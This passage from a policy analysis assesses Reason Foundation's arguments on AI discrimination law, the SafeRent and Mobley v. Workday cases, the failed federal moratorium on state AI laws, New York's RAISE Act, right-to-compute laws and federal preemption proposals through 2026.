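Sidorova briefly argued that existing law was enough in Texas, noting that HB 1709 defined algorithmic discrimination as conduct that already violated state or federal law. That is correct, but it seems inconsistent with the foundation's complaint that Colorado's act departed from existing law, since that act also covered only unlawful discrimination. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, likewise told Meyer that the Texas bill would add "a third layer of regulation."

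In Reason Foundation's *Existing laws already fight AI housing discrimination*, Max Gulker and Gregory Ferenstein support the argument with a case in which renters won a settlement without needing an AI law. Mary Louis, a Massachusetts renter with a housing voucher, lost an apartment in 2021 after tenant-screening software from SafeRent Solutions gave her a low score. She and another renter, Monica Douglas, sued in 2022, alleging that the scores relied on credit histories and other information with little bearing on whether voucher holders would pay their rent. SafeRent settled for more than $2.2 million and agreed to change parts of its scoring, and a court approved the settlement in late 2024.

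Gulker and Ferenstein also argued that people were relabelling ordinary software as AI. The term "AI" did not appear anywhere in the 43-page complaint, but it was in almost every headline about the settlement. They warned that legislators might accept much stricter rules for an algorithm once it was called AI, even though discrimination law applies to it either way.

This is a good argument against writing a law around the word "AI." HB 1709 covered software that used data to train statistical models. A landlord whose screening formula came from a trained model might have had to assess it for discrimination, while a landlord using a handwritten formula with the same effect would not have. But a legislature can solve this problem by dropping the distinction, as Colorado largely did in 2026. The relabelling argument doesn't show that tenants need no notice or explanation when software of any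 kind scores them.

The suit's federal civil rights claim poses a larger difficulty because it relied on disparate impact. The plaintiffs argued that SafeRent's scores disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic voucher holders, and they didn't have to show that the company intended this. In 2024 Reason Foundation had asked Colorado to limit its definition of discrimination to "specific, intentional conduct." The federal claim would have failed under that rule. The foundation can't easily offer the SafeRent case as proof that existing law works while objecting to the disparate-impact standard that made the claim possible.

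The foundation's best reply is that the two arguments concern different laws. Courts have spent decades setting the limits of disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and a state could leave that doctrine alone while refusing to build new AI duties on it. This position is coherent, but it would require the foundation to accept liability for unintentional discrimination in general, which the 2024 commentary presented as a defect.

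Gulker and Ferenstein ended by saying that going after technology to curb bad results has "no track record of working." Their own example suggests otherwise, since SafeRent changed its product as part of the settlement. SafeRent made the change only after a lawsuit, which is the order the foundation prefers.

### Knowing about the score, and proving harm

Critics of relying on existing law point out that people seldom know an algorithm has scored them. Louis, however, knew a screening service was involved. Federal credit reporting law generally requires a landlord who rejects someone because of a screening report to say so and name the company that supplied it. The foundation's best example therefore came from a market where the law already required notice. It is less clear whether the same law covers software that scores résumés.

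The other difficulty is proof, because the employer or vendor usually holds the data on other applicants. A court can order a company to hand over this data, but only after the applicant has found a lawyer and survived a motion to dismiss. The impact assessments in HB 1709 would have created some of this evidence in advance, but applicants would have had no right to see it.

The federal government has also become a less reliable enforcer. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then moved to close its pending disparate impact charges by the end of September. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal funds. K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence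 Governance Act* (2025) describes HB 149's intent requirement as consistent with the order, though Capriglione introduced the bill more than a month before the order.

The order didn't repeal any statute. Workers and tenants can still bring disparate impact claims, and so can states under their own laws. But relying on existing laws is a weaker answer when federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing one of them. Under the previous administration, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the SafeRent plaintiffs' legal theory, and the EEOC did the same for the applicant in *Mobley v. Workday*.

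### Mobley v. Workday

That case is a harder test of existing law because it concerns hiring and hasn't settled. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its hiring platform. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, which an intent-only rule would not have allowed. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, even though federal employment law doesn't mention software vendors.

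In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed people with similar age discrimination claims to join the case, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California law go forward, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. So existing law has been flexible enough to reach a new kind of defendant, but almost four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

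On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarized its filings. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored, ranked or screened them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, because the data Workday and others produced in the case didn't include it.

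Workday may be right that many of these people never encountered the features. Employers have to switch them on, and the company says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that did as from nearly 500 that did not. That comparison is suggestive, but without rejection rates it can't show whether the software made a difference.

Either way, thousands of applicants are still arguing about whether software scored them, which many could have learned from an employer's notice when they applied. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue separately, but each would have to show that one of the disputed features affected their own application.

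## The patchwork argument and the proposed federal freeze on state AI laws

Congress can bar states from requiring a notice like that. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. The Senate removed the measure in July. Later that year Max Gulker and Marc Scribner urged Congress to try again, in Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation*.

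### The argument for a freeze

Gulker and Scribner began with the Constitution, which gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Nothing about data naturally confines it to one state, they wrote, so "virtually all economic activity involving AI is interstate commerce." If states regulate it anyway, companies could face as many as 50 sets of rules, and a state as large as California could end up setting policy for the whole country.

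They also thought it was too early to write rules for AI because nobody knows which uses will matter most, so legislators have to guess. They thought a bad guess would do more harm than an outdated rule, because it misdirects the technology's development and nobody sees the products that would otherwise have existed. They saw little need for that risk, since existing laws on subjects such as discrimination and housing already apply to AI. They concluded that Congress should block state laws on "the design and performance of AI models" and leave generally applicable laws alone.

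The commerce argument shows that Congress could impose a freeze, but not that it should. States regulate many products that cross their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold there, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. The argument is also stronger for laws on language models, which are the same product in every state, than for laws on how companies use AI to make local decisions. States have long regulated decisions such as whom a Denver company interviews for a job in Denver.

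The proposal also widens during the commentary. Gulker and Scribner first defended a freeze on rules for the design and performance of models. But their examples of bad laws included laws on how people use AI, such as extra duties for businesses that use it in housing and hiring, and bans on AI images of politicians before elections. By the end, they were asking for a freeze on "bills singling out AI," a much larger category that would include Colorado's.

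Their point about guesswork is weakest for laws like Colorado's, because employers and landlords were already using software to score people when legislators wrote these bills. The point applies better to bills on catastrophic risk, though less well than in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Toward a Federal Framework* that this led even the Trump administration to consider government review of the most capable models before release.

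### What the AI Action Plan said

Gulker and Scribner wrote that the White House had "made clear its support for a federal moratorium" in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan's passage on state laws is milder. It says that federal AI funding should not go to states with burdensome AI rules, but that Washington should also "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws." The plan recommends that agencies consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding discretionary money, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) look for state rules that obstruct its work.

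Another commentary, Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House’s pro-innovation artificial intelligence ‘action plan’*, described the plan more accurately. It presented the funding policy as an alternative to a moratorium and as "a more politically directed tool," because agencies whose leaders are close to the president would judge each state. Gulker and Scribner were right that the administration favored a moratorium, which had been part of Trump's agenda in Congress, but they cited the wrong document as evidence.

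### The moratorium and its defeat

Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* quotes the House version of the freeze, which would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Because the ban applied to enforcement, it would have covered existing laws as well as new ones.

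Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but excludes provisions that don't mainly concern the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the freeze to federal funding. States that regulated AI could have lost their share of $500 million in new broadband and AI infrastructure funding, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explained.

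Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected that this endangered laws protecting children and recording artists. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the freeze to five years and exempted generally applicable laws on subjects such as deceptive business practices, children's safety online and the use of a person's name, image or voice. An exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

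The deal collapsed when Blackburn withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

### Whether the compromise would have blocked Colorado's law

Gregory Ferenstein thought the compromise could still succeed in a later bill. In Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium*, Ferenstein wrote that it would have let states regulate harmful uses such as deceptive political videos, but kept them from interfering with companies such as Google as they developed language models. It would probably have blocked a new version of California's SB 1047, for example.

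This makes the compromise sound narrower than it was. The Senate text kept the House's reference to automated decision systems, which describes a résumé-screening tool much better than a language model. Supporters of the freeze expected it to reach such tools. R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* welcomed the limits the freeze would place on new state rules for automated decisions. The institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* expected the freeze to cover, at a minimum, state standards for AI design, performance, data handling and documentation, and Colorado's 2024 act required a great deal of documentation.

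The compromise exempted generally applicable laws on deceptive trade practices. Colorado could have claimed this exemption because its act made violations a deceptive trade practice, but it would probably have lost because the act's duties applied only to AI. The 2026 replacement no longer depends on a definition of AI, but it would have been vulnerable too because it still regulates automated decisions.

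Colorado could also have kept its law by turning down the money. Split evenly among 50 states, $500 million comes to $10 million each, and some states might have decided their AI laws were worth more than that.

Ferenstein also seems to differ from Gulker and Scribner on which laws states could keep. He gave rules on deceptive political videos as an example, while they listed bans on AI images of politicians among the laws that single out AI. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, told *Reason* that the compromise's "undue or disproportionate burden" wording would produce litigation and might fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the freeze, thought the exemption made those laws safer.

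### New York's RAISE Act

Reason Foundation has also opposed state rules for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* discussed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025. The bill would have required developers that had spent more than $100 million on training to publish a safety plan, undergo an independent review every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

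The foundation objected mainly to the attorney general's power. The legislature had not defined "unreasonable risk" or set a probability threshold, so officials would decide what the law required. The complaint about vagueness is reasonable, but the attorney general would still have had to persuade a court. Consumer protection statutes, the foundation's preferred alternative, also ban "unfair" or "deceptive" practices without listing them all, and leave attorneys general to decide which ones to pursue.

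The commentary also makes a large factual error by defining a critical harm as one that seriously hurts "100 million people" or causes $1 billion in damage. The bill's figure was 100 people. CSIS puts the casualty threshold in current state frontier bills at 50 to 100 deaths. The mistake makes the bill look almost irrelevant to any plausible accident, which weakens the argument that it reached too far.

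The claim that existing law is enough is harder to make for this bill. The foundation quoted the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, saying that no law required AI companies to have safety plans or to follow them, and it did not name a law that did.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a much milder version of New York's RAISE Act before signing it in December 2025. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the final act dropped the ban on unreasonable risk, lowered the fines and narrowed incident reporting. That removed the foundation's main target. But the act created a state office that can add transparency requirements by regulation, so the worry about executive power still has some basis.

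### Objections from the right, and the foundation's answers

Much of the opposition to the freeze came from Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors wrote that it "threatens to undo all the work states have done" against the misuse of AI. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) quotes what Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders wrote after the Senate vote: "This is how you take on big tech!" Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who is close to libertarians on many issues, called the freeze federal overreach that would prevent states from experimenting.

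Paul's objection is the most awkward one for a libertarian think tank because it uses the foundation's own premise that nobody knows how AI will develop. If that's true, nobody knows which rules will work either, and states can find out by trying different ones. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* gives the example of Tennessee, which in 2024 became the first state to protect musicians against AI copies of their voices. A freeze might have prevented that law. A ten-year freeze is also a guess that states will need no new AI rules for a decade.

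Ferenstein replied to the governors that the compromise preserved their power over harmful uses. Gulker and Scribner did not discuss state experiments directly, but their argument about California is a partial answer. An experiment is useful when other states can watch from outside, which they can't do if companies apply California's rules everywhere. Gulker and Scribner also thought it "all but impossible" for 50 legislatures to show restraint at the same time.

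Both sides can cite Colorado, which replaced a flawed law before it took effect. That is roughly how an experiment should go, but companies spent two years preparing for rules that never applied. According to *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Governor Polis, a Democrat, endorsed the idea of a moratorium.

### How much of a patchwork there is

Supporters of the freeze often cited the number of bills. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) put the number at more than 1,000 in mid-2025. Adam Thierer told Reason about a "growing patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws," but the magazine counted nearly 100 laws in force and nearly 1,000 bills pending. Most bills fail, and companies have to comply only with those that become law. The number of laws is also a poor measure of burden, because a ban on cloned voices and a duty to assess every hiring tool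 each count as one law.

The laws on frontier models are now quite similar. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that New York's final act copies much of its text from California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Both apply their strictest rules to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both also let a company meet state requirements by following a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent. Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded that the many conflicting rules some had feared had "largely not come to pass."

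That assessment dates from February 2026, and the laws have since diverged a little. Illinois has approved a frontier bill, SB 315, that requires outside audits, while California and New York only ask companies to disclose whether they use them. CSIS nevertheless found the same core duties in nearly all the state bills it compared, and noted that the strictest proposals had failed while more modest ones became law.

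State rules on automated decisions differ more. Suppose the Denver company with the résumé-screening tool also hires in Los Angeles and Dallas. From January 2027, it must send explanations to rejected applicants in Colorado. In California, its duties depend on whether a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. In Texas, it must not use AI with the intent to discriminate, but it doesn't have to tell applicants anything. The company could run three procedures or give everyone the Colorado explanation.

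If the company chose the second, Colorado would set its policy nationwide, as Gulker and Scribner feared a large state would, but the company would have one procedure instead of three. The two complaints are therefore partly at odds, since a company that follows the strictest state's rules everywhere avoids most of the patchwork. New York's decision to copy California also weakens the claim about conflicting rules and strengthens the one about California's influence.

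The patchwork argument is stronger when it concerns definitions. A Lawfare article warned that open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" and "substantial factor" would create uncertainty once several states had adopted them. Colorado's 2024 act and the Texas bill HB 1709 defined "substantial factor" differently, so the same tool could have been high-risk in one state and not in the other. But neither definition took effect. Gulker and Scribner did not estimate what differing state laws cost, and their case depends more on laws they expected than on those already in force.

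### The right to compute

Gulker and Scribner recommended that, without a federal freeze, states limit themselves by passing "right to compute" laws. Montana passed the first, SB 212, in 2025. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." The code's *Definitions* (2025) describes such an interest as one "of the highest order" that less restrictive means cannot achieve.

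This resembles strict scrutiny, the test courts use for laws that restrict fundamental rights such as free speech. A state defending an ordinary business regulation usually needs to show only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. Suppose Montana required employers to complete an impact assessment for each hiring tool, and a court treated that as a restriction on computing. The state would have to show that:

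- preventing discrimination in hiring is a compelling interest, which courts would probably accept;
- the assessments are necessary, which would take evidence that the tools discriminate and that assessments help;
- no lighter measure would work, such as a notice to applicants or better enforcement of existing law.

The last of these would be the hardest. The test also seems to conflict with the foundation's view that AI should get no special rules, because it gives computing a protection that other business tools lack. An employer could challenge a rule about its screening software under a much stricter standard than a rule about its paper application form.

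These laws are weaker than they sound, however, because a legislature can override an ordinary statute by passing another one. In its October 2025 testimony, *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute*, Reason Foundation said the bill "requires a state legislature to carefully weigh" compliance burdens. But according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's analysis, the bill as introduced restricted state agencies and local governments. It would not have stopped the legislature from passing a new AI law.

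The foundation supported the Ohio bill but wanted two changes. It feared that a clause on AI-generated content would let the state punish an AI company for what a user did with its model, and that local governments could use nuisance law against data centers they had already approved. A House committee approved an amended bill in June 2026. The version in the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* requires risk management policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls, so even this bill has a rule specific to AI.

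Caden Rosenbaum raised the same concern about nuisance claims in January 2026 in Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026). The New Hampshire House passed the bill by voice vote, but it did not become law. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as sent to interim study.

### Federal preemption since December 2025

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* reported that the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to study whether it could withhold rural broadband money from them. The order could not cancel any state law by itself, because a president generally can't preempt state law without Congress, as LawAI (the Institute for Law and AI) explained about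 an earlier draft. The lawsuits have mattered more. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement of its 2024 act the same day the Justice Department joined xAI's case against it, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026).

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones." Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes those words with approval. That month, Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, proposed her own "one federal rulebook for AI." Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that her draft included a duty of care for developers and protections for children.

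In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years but let states regulate AI use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

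The sponsors narrowed that part in July in a new bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the bill would block new state duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws and state rules on how businesses use AI.

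| Proposal | State laws it would block | Effect on a law like Colorado's |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Laws regulating AI or automated decisions, for ten years | Blocked |
| Senate compromise, 2025 | Similar laws, for five years, in states that took the money | Probably blocked |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Mostly unaffected; developers' duties in doubt |
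| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic risk | Probably unaffected |

The FRONTIER Act roughly matches Ferenstein's distinction between developing AI and using it. But it would replace the state laws with stricter federal ones that require annual audits for large developers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Gulker and Scribner had wanted Congress to block state rules without writing new ones, because the day for comprehensive AI legislation "has not arrived."

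Senators were negotiating a similar exchange in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills.
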